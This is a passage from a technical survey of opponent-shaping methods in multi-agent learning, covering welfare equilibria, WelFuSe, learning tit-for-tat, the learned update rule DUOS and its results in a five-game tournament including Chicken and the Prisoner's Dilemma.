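M-FOS, SHAPER and the second version of the Good Shepherd don't need the opponent's payoffs, but they do need an opponent that repeatedly restarts its learning from scratch during training. A real negotiating partner won't do this, so a developer would have to train the agent on simulated learners and hope that real ones learn in a similar way. Khan and colleagues tested a small departure from this assumption, using a learner that stopped updating after two episodes. SHAPER detected the change and began to exploit the learner's fixed strategy, earning -0.8 per round in the Prisoner's Dilemma, compared with -1.25 when it had no memory of earlier episodes.

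## Welfare equilibria, a remedy for crashes between copies in Chicken

Levi and colleagues suggest that LOLA agents crash into each other in Chicken because a strategy that is ideal against an opponent who adapts can be disastrous against an opponent who is using it too. Bad predictions of each other are another possible cause, but better predictions of how an adaptive opponent would respond do not solve this problem. Levi and colleagues propose that an agent should sometimes maximize something other than its own payoff, even if its only goal is a high payoff for itself.

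### Shaping methods as approximate commitments

The argument starts from the Stackelberg strategy, which earns the most if the opponent sees it and plays a best response. Let $R^x(x,y)$ and $R^y(x,y)$ be the payoffs of two players who use strategies $x$ and $y$. The opponent's best response to $x$ and the first player's Stackelberg strategy are

$$y^*(x) = \arg\max_y R^y(x,y), \qquad x^* = \arg\max_x R^x(x, y^*(x)).$$

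A learning algorithm usually can't solve either problem exactly, so it has to approximate both. Levi and colleagues show that several known methods differ only in how they do this. Suppose that the agent improves $x$ by one gradient step at a time:

- **LookAhead** replaces the best response with the opponent's current strategy plus one gradient step, and treats the result as a constant.
- **Exact LOLA** also takes one step for the opponent, but accounts for how that step depends on $x$. Adding a straight-line approximation of the payoff gives the original LOLA, and SOS blends LOLA with LookAhead.
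- **The Good Shepherd** of Balaguer and colleagues takes many gradient steps for the opponent.

M-FOS fits less well because it learns from experience how to influence its opponent. But against an opponent that always plays a best response, it should also end up close to the Stackelberg strategy.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, reaches the same conclusion by looking at the gradient of a player who commits first:

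$$\frac{d}{dx} R^x(x, y^*(x)) = \frac{\partial R^x}{\partial x} + \left(\frac{dy^*}{dx}\right)^{\top} \frac{\partial R^x}{\partial y}.$$

A naive learner uses only the first term. The second term, which shaping methods approximate, measures what the player gains by changing the opponent's response.

This term isn't harmful in itself. Garrido-Merchán describes a zero-sum game in which one player earns $xy$ and the other earns $-xy$. Two naive learners who both start at 0.5 spiral away from the equilibrium at zero, and their distance from it grows from 0.707 to 0.907 in 50 steps. If one of them anticipates the other's next step, the distance shrinks to 0.502.

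The formula also suggests new methods. Levi and colleagues built one, SaGa, which tries many random changes to the opponent's strategy and assumes the opponent will make the most profitable one. They tested it on the Impossible Market, a game with no Nash equilibrium. Naive learners and exact LOLA agents cycle there, and their payoffs periodically fall to a low that is typically below -1. SaGa agents settled on the Stackelberg strategies, which give each player a payoff of 0. If one player then switched to a best response, the other would get -0.654, which is still better than the low points of the cycle.

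A second new method, SaSa, also uses random sampling to improve the agent's own strategy, so it can leave poor solutions that gradient steps never would. In Stag Hunt, naive learners and exact LOLA agents often ended up hunting the smaller animal, whereas SaSa agents consistently hunted stag. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, SaSa averaged -0.73 against a naive learner, which got -1.98. Mutual cooperation gives each player -1, so SaSa had probably learned extortion. It used only 20 random samples for each player in that test, which was enough for a strategy with a handful of parameters but is unlikely to be enough for a large neural network.

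### When both players commit

In many games, two players can both use their Stackelberg strategies without trouble. In Stag Hunt, for example, both hunt stag. Levi and colleagues call such games coincidental, because the equilibrium that is best for one player is usually also best for the other. In a non-coincidental game, the pair of Stackelberg strategies is not a Nash equilibrium. Chicken is the clearest case, and they use these payoffs:

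| Chicken | Swerve | Stay |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | -1, 1 |
| **Stay** | 1, -1 | -100, -100 |

As in the other versions of Chicken, the Stackelberg strategy is to stay. A driver who stays expects a payoff of 1, but if both stay, each gets -100.

The same thing happens in the Ultimatum game. The proposer commits to an unfair offer, expecting the responder to accept it rather than get nothing, while the responder commits to rejecting unfair offers, expecting the proposer to make a fair one. The responder then rejects the offer, and both get nothing.

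In experiments by Levi and colleagues, exact LOLA agents crashed into their copies in Chicken when each assumed a step size of 25 for the other. The original LOLA's straight-line approximation therefore can't be the only cause of crashes, but the Stackelberg account doesn't explain why exact LOLA swerved in the tests by Willi and colleagues. The account also leaves out SOS, on the grounds that SOS already corrects for arrogance, although SOS crashed in the earlier tests too. The problem persisted in a 2026 tournament, where SHAPER and M-FOS had the lowest self-play scores in Chicken. That tournament, reported by Lee, Wang and colleagues in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, did not include the remedy proposed by Levi and colleagues.

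### Maximizing something other than one's own payoff

That remedy keeps the assumption that the opponent plays a best response but changes what the agent maximizes. The agent chooses a welfare function $w$, which scores an outcome from both players' payoffs, and plays

$$x_{WE} = \arg\max_x w(x, y^*(x)).$$

Levi and colleagues call this a welfare equilibrium strategy. The name can mislead, because each player works out its strategy alone and two such strategies need not be best responses to each other. They consider three welfare functions:

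- **Greedy:** the agent's own payoff, $R^x$. This gives the Stackelberg strategy.
- **Egalitarian:** the lower of the two payoffs, $\min(R^x, R^y)$.
- **Fairness:** the difference between the payoffs, counted as a loss, $-|R^x - R^y|$.

To see what the egalitarian function does in Chicken, suppose one driver swerves with probability $p$. The other driver's expected payoff is $-(1-p)$ for swerving and $p - 100(1-p)$ for staying, and these are equal when $p$ is 0.99.

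If $p$ is below 0.99, the other driver's best response is to swerve. The other driver then has the lower payoff, $-(1-p)$, which improves as $p$ rises. If $p$ is above 0.99, the other driver stays, and the first driver's payoff drops to between -1.99 and -1. The egalitarian choice is therefore to swerve with probability 0.99, which makes the lower payoff -0.01.

If both drivers do this, they play the game's mixed equilibrium and each averages about -0.01. They crash once in 10,000 rounds, and these crashes account for the whole loss.

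The strategy also removes the reward for bullying. Against an egalitarian driver, a driver who always stays gets 1 in 99% of rounds and -100 in the rest, an average of -0.01, which is the same as the average from swerving. But the egalitarian driver averages -1.99 against this bully, while always swerving would guarantee at least -1. The strategy is therefore not quite safe in Powers and Shoham's sense, because it can fall 0.99 below the security value, compared with 99 for the Stackelberg strategy.

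The egalitarian function fails in Bach or Stravinsky. The lower payoff is 1 at either concert, so the function scores them equally, and two players who break the tie differently both get 0. Under the fairness function, each player instead chooses their own favourite composer with probability 2/3. Both then earn only 2/3 on average, because they choose different concerts in five rounds out of nine.

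This result treats the players equally, but they give up most of what they could gain from meeting. If both went to the same concert every time, even the less fortunate player would get 1, and taking turns would give each player an average of 1.5. The average of 2/3 is also no more than the security value, and the strategy doesn't guarantee even that much against a stubborn opponent.

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) reports a similar habit in negotiations between language models. In 12.5% of rounds, both models asked for the same amount of a shared resource, and nearly half of these equal splits coincided with a suboptimal outcome. The models needed the resources for different projects, so an unequal split could have served them better.

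Levi and colleagues invented the Eagle game to show that the fairness function can also do worse than the egalitarian one:

| Eagle game | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 1 | -4, -1 |
| **Defect** | -2, -3 | 2, 3 |

The row player's Stackelberg strategy is to cooperate and the column player's is to defect. The resulting outcome is the worst for the row player and a bad one for the column player. The egalitarian function leads both to defect, because the lower of the two players' payoffs is then 2 instead of 1. The fairness function leads to payoffs of zero.

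These are the payoffs when both players use the same function:

| Game | Greedy | Egalitarian | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | -100, -100 | -0.01, -0.01 | -0.01, -0.01 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 0, 0 | Tie between the concerts | 0.67, 0.67 |
| Eagle game | -4, -1 | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Tandem | -30, -30 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Levi and colleagues know of no single function that leads to a desirable equilibrium in every game.

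### Why a selfish player might not be greedy

The greedy function is by definition the best choice against an opponent who always plays a best response. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) explains that it is also the best choice in the long run against learners with no swap regret.

But the greedy function can be a bad choice against another player who is also choosing a welfare function. Levi and colleagues show this with the Tandem game, limiting each rider's effort to between -2 and 3:

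| Tandem | Greedy | Egalitarian or fairness |
|---|---|---|
| **Greedy** | -30, -30 | -6.24, -11.24 |
| **Egalitarian or fairness** | -11.24, -6.24 | 0, 0 |

If the other rider is greedy, a rider gets -30 by being greedy too and -11.24 otherwise. If the other rider isn't greedy, a rider gets -6.24 by being greedy and 0 otherwise. The greedy function is therefore strictly dominated, and a purely selfish rider should choose one of the others.

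The size of these losses depends on the upper limit on how hard a rider can pedal. A greedy rider expects the other to ease off by exactly as much as it pushes, so it always pedals as hard as it can, and without a limit it would have no best strategy. The greedy function would still be strictly dominated under any limit above 0.5, the level an egalitarian rider chooses.

The case against greed is weaker in Chicken. Against an egalitarian driver, greedy and egalitarian drivers both average -0.01. Against a greedy driver, an egalitarian driver loses 1.99, while a greedy one loses 100. But if the opponent is a learner who can be taught to swerve, a greedy driver earns 1 per round and an egalitarian one only about 0.01. The right welfare function therefore depends on the type of opponent, which the agent may not know in advance.

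### Choosing a welfare function by trial

Welfare Function Search, or WelFuSe, learns from experience which function to use. It needs a list of welfare functions and a shaping method that can maximize any of them. Levi and colleagues used the three functions above with exact LOLA, and ran 100 games in parallel:

1. In each game, WelFuSe picks a welfare function at random.
2. Exact LOLA maximizes that function for 1,000 learning steps, assuming that the opponent is a naive learner.
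3. WelFuSe records its own final payoff in each game, whatever function it was maximizing. All players then go back to fresh strategies.
4. To choose a function for each game in the next episode, WelFuSe draws one past result at random for each function and picks the function with the highest result.

Random draws in step 4 let WelFuSe keep trying functions that did well only some of the time. In the first episode of self-play, about a third of the greedy agents meet another greedy agent, so results for the greedy function include crashes.

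Levi and colleagues tested WelFuSe in Chicken without telling it which opponent it faced. Against naive learners, it soon dropped the egalitarian and fairness functions, and by the third episode it did as well as exact LOLA. Against a copy of itself, it dropped the greedy function and used a mixture of the other two, and the copies avoided the crashes that had occurred between exact LOLA agents.

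However, the test covers only one game and two kinds of opponent, with results averaged over five training runs. Neither opponent was a driver who never swerves. Against such a driver, WelFuSe would learn to drop the greedy function, but the best response is to swerve every time, and none of the three functions leads to that strategy. The egalitarian and fairness strategies would both get -1.99, compared with -1 for always swerving.

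The procedure also depends on opponents that start afresh after every episode. A real opponent would remember being bullied in the first episode and might refuse to cooperate in the second. WelFuSe uses only results from the latest episode, so once no game is using a function, the published algorithm cannot try it again. This could be a problem when opponents change. If WelFuSe had dropped the egalitarian function while playing naive learners and then met a copy that had done the same, both would be greedy.

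### Payoff scales and the arrogance penalty

The egalitarian and fairness functions compare one player's payoff with the other's, so they depend on how each player's payoffs are measured. Adding 3 to each of the column player's payoffs in the Eagle game doesn't change which outcomes it prefers or its best responses. But mutual cooperation now gives both players 4, while mutual defection gives the row player 2 and the column player 6, so the egalitarian function switches from favoring defection to favoring cooperation.

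Levi and colleagues correct for this by measuring each payoff against what the player would get as a successful leader. They call this the Stackelberg baseline. The arrogance penalty is how far a player falls below the baseline when both players try to lead. In Chicken, the baseline is 1 and the penalty is 101. The corrected payoff is

$$\frac{\text{payoff} - \text{Stackelberg baseline}}{|\text{arrogance penalty}|}.$$

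In the original Eagle game, the baselines are 4 for the row player and 3 for the column player. When both try to lead, they get -4 and -1, so the penalties are 8 and 4. Mutual defection scores -0.25 for the row player and 0 for the column player, and mutual cooperation scores 0 and -0.5. The egalitarian function selects mutual defection because its lower score, -0.25, is higher than the -0.5 under mutual cooperation. Adding 3 to the column player's payoffs also raises its baseline by 3, so the choice stays the same.

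To use the correction, an agent must work out both players' Stackelberg strategies before it can start looking for its welfare strategy, which requires knowing the opponent's payoffs. Levi and colleagues leave a more practical version to future work. The Chicken results don't test the correction, because it makes no difference to the egalitarian strategy in a symmetric game.

### Well-meaning agents that disagree

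In Chicken, the egalitarian and fairness functions lead to the same strategy, so it didn't matter that the WelFuSe copies used a mixture of both. In other games, two agents with different welfare functions may fail to cooperate even though neither is greedy. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement.

They define a bargaining problem as a game with several efficient equilibria over which the players have conflicting preferences. If the game is symmetric, there is often an obvious compromise. In Bach or Stravinsky, the players could toss a coin they both see and go to the concert it selects, for an average of 1.5 each. This compromise would be acceptable under every welfare function that treats the players alike. A player who works out a welfare equilibrium strategy alone has no shared coin, so the fairness function yields only 2/3.

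If the game is asymmetric, reasonable functions can disagree. In the modified concert game, where Bach gives the larger total and Stravinsky the larger minimum, a third function, the product of the two payoffs, favours a shared coin toss between them. Nor does theory single out one function as the best. Stastny and colleagues compare four well-known functions, using three properties that theorists have considered desirable:

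| Welfare function | Ignores payoff units | Ignores irrelevant options | Better options hurt nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total payoff | No | Yes | No |
| Lowest gain | No | Yes | Yes |
| Product of gains (Nash) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gains in proportion to each player's maximum (Kalai–Smorodinsky) | Yes | No | Yes |

Gains here are relative to what the players get if bargaining fails. Each function lacks at least one of the properties, so two careful developers could easily choose different functions.

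Stastny and colleagues measured the damage with a version of tit-for-tat for complex games. The agent learns a plan that maximizes a welfare function, and it punishes an opponent who departs from the plan. They also built a flexible version that accepts more than one welfare function. Before punishing, it checks whether the opponent is following another function on its list, and if so, it picks again at random from the list.

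The agents played a modified Coin Game. Two players can collect a cooperation coin only by moving onto it together, and this always gives the largest total payoff but favours one of them. A second coin, which only one player can collect, lets the other catch up. Some agents maximized the total payoff, some also penalized inequality, and the flexible agents accepted either aim. A score of 1 means that the outcome was the best possible under at least one of the two functions:

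| Row player's aim | Opponent: total | Opponent: equality | Opponent: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Equality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The disagreement did great harm in one direction, where the score was 0.12, and almost none in the other, where it was 0.92, probably because the players' positions differ. If the disadvantaged player wants equality and collects the second coin, an agent that maximizes the total mistakes this for defection and punishes it. If the disadvantaged player is content with the largest total, there is nothing to punish. In the low-scoring case, making the opponent flexible raised the score to 0.69, and making the row player flexible raised it to 0.91.

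A flexible agent lets a stubborn opponent get its way, and the definition of equilibrium makes this hard to avoid. If the opponent is playing its part of an equilibrium, the agent can do no better than its own payoff in that equilibrium, so giving in is a best response. But if developers know that an agent gives in, they have a reason to make their own agents stubborn, and two stubborn agents can do very badly. Stastny and colleagues proved that in some repeated games, agents that would each reach an optimal outcome with a like-minded partner end up punishing each other forever.

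### Learning tit-for-tat

Developers can also agree on a welfare function in advance and build agents that enforce it. *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning* (Clifton and Riché, 2020) treats the choice of a learning algorithm as a move in a larger game between developers. A pair of algorithms is a learning equilibrium if neither developer would gain by deploying a different one. The paper proposes learning tit-for-tat, which learns to maximize the agreed function and punishes an opponent that isn't doing the same.

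Clifton and Riché proved that two such agents form a learning equilibrium and reach an outcome at least locally optimal under the welfare function. The proof assumes that each agent can check that the other is following the agreed algorithm, and that certain technical conditions hold. The punishments end after a limited time, unlike those of a grim-trigger player, and only need to leave the opponent worse off than if it had cooperated.

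In practice, an agent sees only its opponent's actions and has to infer what the opponent is learning. *Towards cooperation in learning games* (Clifton and Riché, 2020) develops a version that fits two models to those actions. One assumes the opponent is using a particular method to learn to maximize the players' total payoff, and the other allows any behaviour. If the flexible model fits clearly better, the agent concludes that the opponent has defected and punishes it for one episode of 20 rounds. The agent announces the punishment so the opponent doesn't mistake it for a new defection.

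Clifton and Riché tested the algorithm in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. Copies of the agent learned to cooperate fully, as did an exploiter that simulated the agent's test and acted selfishly whenever it expected to go undetected. The agent punished a selfish naive learner, but the learner didn't start cooperating, and both got low payoffs.

Learning tit-for-tat did less well over short periods. In 4,000 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives each player -1 and mutual defection -2, two lenient copies averaged -1.11 each. Two stricter copies, which punished on less evidence, averaged -1.28 and -1.20. Leniency also had a drawback, because a lenient agent averaged -1.41 against an exploiter that was given its level of leniency, while the exploiter got -0.98.

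The larger problem is that the test defines cooperation too narrowly. An agent from another developer might maximize the lowest payoff, or maximize the total by a different method, and learning tit-for-tat could punish it for either. Punishment would also be more dangerous in Chicken than in the games that Clifton and Riché used, because a driver punishes the other by staying on course, which may cause a crash.

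### What developers would have to agree on

Developers who agree on a welfare function may still build agents that clash. Clifton (2020) points out in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* that many pairs of strategies can maximize the same function. In the symmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, for instance, the total payoff and the lowest payoff are the same whichever concert the players attend together. The developers would therefore also have to agree on which equilibrium to play.

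In an asymmetric version of Chicken, Clifton describes several solutions that someone could defend as fair. Taking turns gives the players average payoffs of 1.75 and 0.5. They could equalize their payoffs by using one outcome twelve times for every seven times they use the other. Or the second player might demand more than either arrangement gives, arguing that it can hurt the first player more than the first can hurt it.

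Clifton suggests that developers could build a single agent together, or agree on a compatible pair of agents. If neither is feasible, they could at least agree on how their agents will bargain when the stakes are high.

They may also need to agree on how their agents form beliefs. Suppose one agent threatens another, and the target would lose 10 by giving in and 100 if the threat were carried out. The target should give in if it thinks the chance that the threatener is committed to carrying out the threat is above 10%. A threatener that can commit itself may do so because it believes the target puts this chance at 30%. If the target actually puts it at 5%, the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, which is the worst outcome for both.

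If both agents used the same estimate and knew it, the threatener would commit only when the target was going to give in, and this mistake would not happen. But the agents can't get a shared estimate by averaging the ones they report, because the target would gain by understating its own. Clifton suggests that developers agree beforehand on a standard for judging how well an estimate fits the evidence that both agents have seen.

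## A learned update rule and its five-game tournament

Researchers derived LOLA's update by hand, and WelFuSe only selects which hand-written welfare function such an update should maximize. Lee and colleagues' method, DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping), uses machine learning to find the update rule itself.

The idea of a learned update rule comes from single-agent reinforcement learning. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that determines how agents learn. A large population of agents used this network in many environments, and the researchers adjusted it according to how well the agents did. The resulting rule matched or beat the best hand-designed methods on several benchmarks, including some with environments not used in its training. Games are harder because the opponent may be learning too, so an update that works early may fail later.

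### Two levels of learning

In games with two actions, DUOS plays a memory-one strategy. It keeps this strategy fixed for a match of 20 rounds, and then a second network, the meta-network, changes it. A lifetime is a series of matches against one opponent, and it starts with a random strategy. The meta-network does not change after training.

For each of the five situations that a memory-one strategy distinguishes, the meta-network receives four facts about the last match:

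- the share of rounds spent in that situation
- an estimate of how often the opponent then chose the first action
- the agent's own probability of choosing that action
- the agent's average payoff.

It also receives the agent's own payoff table and keeps a memory of earlier matches, but it never receives the opponent's payoffs, strategy or learning method.

For each situation, the meta-network produces a number between -1 and 1 and adds it to the log-odds of the first action, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the action's probability. At a probability of 50% the log-odds are 0, and adding 1 raises the probability to 73%. The agent therefore needs at least three matches to go from cooperating half the time to cooperating 95% of the time.

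To train the meta-network, Lee and colleagues simulated lifetimes of 100 matches. They averaged the agent's results over the first 10, 25, 50 and 100 matches, which favours rules that work quickly. They also added random noise to every change and ran four lifetimes from the same starting strategies. Each noisy change $\tilde{y}_k$ then contributed

$$(G_k - b_k)\,\nabla_\eta \log \pi_\eta(\tilde{y}_k \mid H_k)$$

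to the gradient. Here $G_k$ is the weighted payoff after the change, $b_k$ is the average of the same quantity in the other three lifetimes, $\eta$ stands for the meta-network's parameters, and $H_k$ is the agent's record so far. Changes that led to above-average payoffs become more likely. Unlike LOLA, this method needs no derivatives of the opponent's learning, but it does need simulated opponents that can start again thousands of times.

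### Average credit in self-play

In the first stage of training, 40% of the weight went to self-play and 40% to naive learners. The other 20% went to fixed players, half of which almost always cooperated and half of which almost always defected. The meta-network had to infer from the play which kind of opponent it faced.

Training credited the agent with its own payoff against other opponents, but in self-play it credited both copies with the average of their two payoffs. In Lee and colleagues' version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each player 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Averaging turns the 5 and the 0 into 2.5 each. A copy then gets 3 instead of 2.5 for cooperating with a cooperator, and 2.5 instead of 1 for cooperating with a defector. Averaging therefore removes the dilemma, because cooperation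 is the better choice whatever the other copy does.

This is a reasonable goal for a developer who expects copies of an agent to meet, because in a symmetric game the average payoff of two copies is also what either copy can expect. But it means that training directly rewarded copies of DUOS for cooperating, so their cooperation doesn't show that selfish learners would discover it by themselves. The harder achievement is that one rule can cooperate with its copy and exploit a naive learner without being told which it is playing.

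### PSRO and training against exploiters

The second stage borrows from Policy-Space Response Oracles, or PSRO, which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. PSRO builds up a collection of strategies for each player:

1. It estimates how every strategy in the collection does against every other and enters the payoffs in a table.
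2. It treats the table as a small game and chooses a mixture of strategies for each player, often a Nash equilibrium.
3. It trains a new strategy for each player as a best response to the other players' mixture.
4. It adds the new strategies to the collection and repeats.

In rock-paper-scissors, a collection of strategies that starts with rock first gains paper, which beats rock. The equilibrium of the game with only those two is to play paper, so the next addition is scissors, which beats paper. The equilibrium of the full game is to play each a third of the time, and no new strategy can improve on it.

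Training against varied opponents can also make agents less dependent on familiar partners. Lanctot and colleagues tested this in laser tag. Agents that had trained together lost between 34% and 72% of their reward, depending on the map, when paired with agents from other training runs. A parallel version of PSRO reduced the loss to between 5.5% and 15%.

PSRO is less dependable in general-sum games because it can settle on one equilibrium and never explore the others. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a form of overfitting. Suppose both players in Bach or Stravinsky start with a single strategy, going to Bach. The best response to Bach is Bach, so the search ends without preparing either player for someone who chooses Stravinsky.

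*Neural Population Learning beyond Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Liu, Marris and colleagues, 2024) presents NeuPL-JPSRO, an extension that handles general-sum games with any number of players. It searches for a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which players follow a shared signal, such as a traffic light, and none would gain by deciding in advance to ignore it. The method stores all the strategies in one neural network, so new strategies can reuse skills that earlier ones learned. In one test, one player controlled the front legs of a simulated cheetah and another controlled the rear legs. The rear player learned to test its partner, then cooperate with it or, if it was incompetent, take over the whole body.

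NeuPL-JPSRO approached an equilibrium in all six of the smaller games tested, but it offers no control over which equilibrium it reaches. In two games where players had shared interests, it missed the one with the highest total payoff. To follow the equilibrium it reaches, players also need a common signal, which agents from different developers may not have.

DUOS is a rule for learning during play, whereas PSRO and its extensions compute strategies before play begins. Those extensions include the variants in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026), which were found by having a language model rewrite PSRO's code.

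Lee and colleagues adapted PSRO by training opponents against the rule. In each of six rounds, they froze the rule and trained an exploiter to earn as much as possible from it over a lifetime. The exploiter could see DUOS's current strategy before choosing its own. They then chose the mixture of exploiters that was hardest for earlier versions of the rule, and resumed training with 30% self-play, 25% naive learners, 30% exploiters and 15% fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat.

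The exploitability measure compares the payoff of a new exploiter, trained against the finished rule, with that of a reference strategy. In matching pennies, where the reference was random play, exploitability fell from 0.376 to 0.144. DUOS won three of its six pairings in that game before exploiter training and all six afterwards.

The benefit was much less clear in general-sum games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the reference was tit-for-tat, exploitability fell from 0.106 to 0.078, a change small enough to be due to chance. The tournament scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken hardly changed. Even the improvement in matching pennies may not be entirely due to the exploiters, because the second stage also added 1,200 training steps to the original 800. There was no comparison with a rule that trained for equally long without exploiters.

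### The tournament

Lee and colleagues entered DUOS and rival methods in a tournament of five games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, matching pennies, Chicken, Stag Hunt and the Coin Game. In the four games with two actions, each pair of methods played 128 lifetimes of 50 matches for every combination of trained agents. A method's score was its average payoff against all opponents except copies of itself. DUOS was trained separately for three of the games, but in Chicken and Stag Hunt it used the rule it had learned in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

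To combine the results, the researchers rescaled each game's scores so that the best method got 1 and the worst got 0. Only four of the methods in the table below played all five games and have an overall mean. The versions of LOLA and POLA in the table estimate the opponent's strategy from its actions. Reciprocator gives its agent extra reward tied to the opponent's payoff.

| Method | Prisoner's Dilemma | Matching pennies | Chicken | Stag Hunt | Coin Game | Mean |
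|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.815 |
| SHAPER | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.713 |
| M-FOS | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.614 |
| Naive learner | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.391 |
| LOLA | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.87 | – | – |
| POLA | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.93 | – | – |
| Reciprocator | 0.16 | – | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |

DUOS came first overall, but its lead depends on Chicken. Over the other four games, SHAPER would average 0.88 and DUOS 0.81. The rescaling also exaggerates the gap in Chicken, where all the raw scores lay between 1.34 and 1.56. DUOS earned 0.17 more per round than SHAPER, which appears in the table as a difference of 0.80.

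### Losing most pairings and leading the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, DUOS earned 2.18 per round, ahead of LOLA with 1.96, although it earned less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings. M-FOS, for example, beat it by 2.00 to 1.73. But DUOS's 1.73 was more than M-FOS and SHAPER earned against each other (1.42 and 1.35, respectively). Similarly, tit-for-tat won Axelrod's tournaments without outscoring any single opponent.

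DUOS's largest payoff came from the naive learner, which it beat by 3.96 to 0.90. Both players began by cooperating about half the time. By the end, the naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. The naive learner would have done better by always defecting, which guarantees 1 per round. It also adjusted its strategy faster than any naive learner DUOS had faced in training, so the rule's success was not limited to the learning speeds it was trained on.

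To find out how DUOS achieved this, Lee and colleagues had it play its final strategy, unchanged, from the start. The naive learner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds by the end. DUOS must therefore have led the learner to cooperate by changing its own strategy during the lifetime, rather than by using a fixed extortion strategy.

Against a copy of itself, DUOS achieved mutual cooperation in 93.4% of all rounds and 99.8% of the final ones. Rules from different training runs also learned to cooperate with each other. This is better evidence than self-play alone, but the runs all used the same training method. DUOS cooperated much less well with agents designed differently. Its best result with them was against LOLA, where DUOS earned 2.58 and LOLA 2.76. Against POLA, DUOS earned only 1.28 and POLA 1.48.

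Stag Hunt reversed the pattern, with DUOS earning more than its opponent in every pairing but coming fifth out of seven. A player can outscore its opponent only by hunting hare while the opponent hunts stag, which earns the hare hunter 3 and the stag hunter 0. Each player gets 4 when both hunt stag, so the methods that did this more often scored higher. In an earlier tournament without SHAPER, a rule trained on Stag Hunt itself earned 3.67 instead of 3.42.

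### Why DUOS crashed in Chicken

In this version of Chicken, two drivers who swerve get 3 each, and two who drive straight crash and get 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. These are the average payoffs per round in several pairings:

| Pairing | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| DUOS and M-FOS | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| DUOS and SHAPER | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| M-FOS and SHAPER | 0.06 | 0.26 |
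| Naive learner and M-FOS | 0.98 | 3.91 |
| DUOS and naive learner | 3.51 | 1.74 |
| DUOS and LOLA | 2.44 | 2.54 |
| Two copies of DUOS | 2.92 | 2.92 |

M-FOS and SHAPER drove straight, and DUOS did not swerve. Any round without a crash gives the two players a total of at least 5, but DUOS and M-FOS averaged a total of 0.41, so they must have crashed in at least about 92% of rounds. The naive learner did much better against M-FOS by swerving and accepting a payoff of 1.

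DUOS therefore wasn't safe in Powers and Shoham's sense. It could have guaranteed itself 1 per round in Chicken but fell about 0.9 short of that against both of these opponents. This is probably because it learned its rule in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is the best response to a constant defector. It received Chicken's payoffs as an input, but it had trained on only one game, so it had little opportunity to learn how different payoffs should change its behaviour.

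M-FOS and SHAPER had trained only against naive learners, which give in to exploitation. Lee and colleagues suggest that this taught the two methods mainly to exploit. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) similarly notes that M-FOS usually learns to exploit when it trains against naive learners but learns to reciprocate when it trains in self-play.

A rule trained on Chicken itself learned to swerve. In the tournament without SHAPER, it scored 2.11, compared with 1.81 for the rule trained on the Prisoner's Dilemma. Against M-FOS it earned 0.98 instead of 0.11, but M-FOS earned 3.87 instead of 0.30. Swerving helped its rivals so much that it placed third despite its higher score, while the Prisoner's Dilemma rule placed first. The Chicken-trained rule was also more exploitable, at 0.89 compared with 0.02.

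Refusing to swerve can pay off only if another player might respond to it. M-FOS and SHAPER could not revise what they had learned in training, so refusing to swerve against them only lowered DUOS's score.

### How comparable the entrants were

The tournament compares training opponents as well as learning methods. DUOS trained partly in self-play, while the tournament versions of M-FOS and SHAPER did not, and this could explain much of the difference in the self-play results. These are rescaled in the same way, and the last row shows a version of M-FOS that trained in self-play but did not enter the tournament:

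| Method | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt | Coin Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Reciprocator | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Naive learner | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| M-FOS | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| SHAPER | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| M-FOS with self-play training | 1.03 | – | – | 1.25 |

With self-play training, M-FOS did slightly better than DUOS in the Prisoner's Dilemma and clearly better in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it was helped somewhat by being able to observe both players' exact strategies. Lee and colleagues also trained a version of DUOS only in self-play, which reached 1.02 and 1.26. A tournament in which every method trained with the same mixture of opponents would show how much the learned rule itself contributes.

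The methods also had different amounts of information. In the games with two actions, M-FOS, Reciprocator and the naive learner received the opponent's exact strategy after each match, and LOLA and POLA knew both players' payoffs. Reciprocator could also play 2,048 practice matches before each update. DUOS had none of these advantages, which makes its lead over those methods more impressive. SHAPER had even less information than DUOS because it did not receive its own payoff table.

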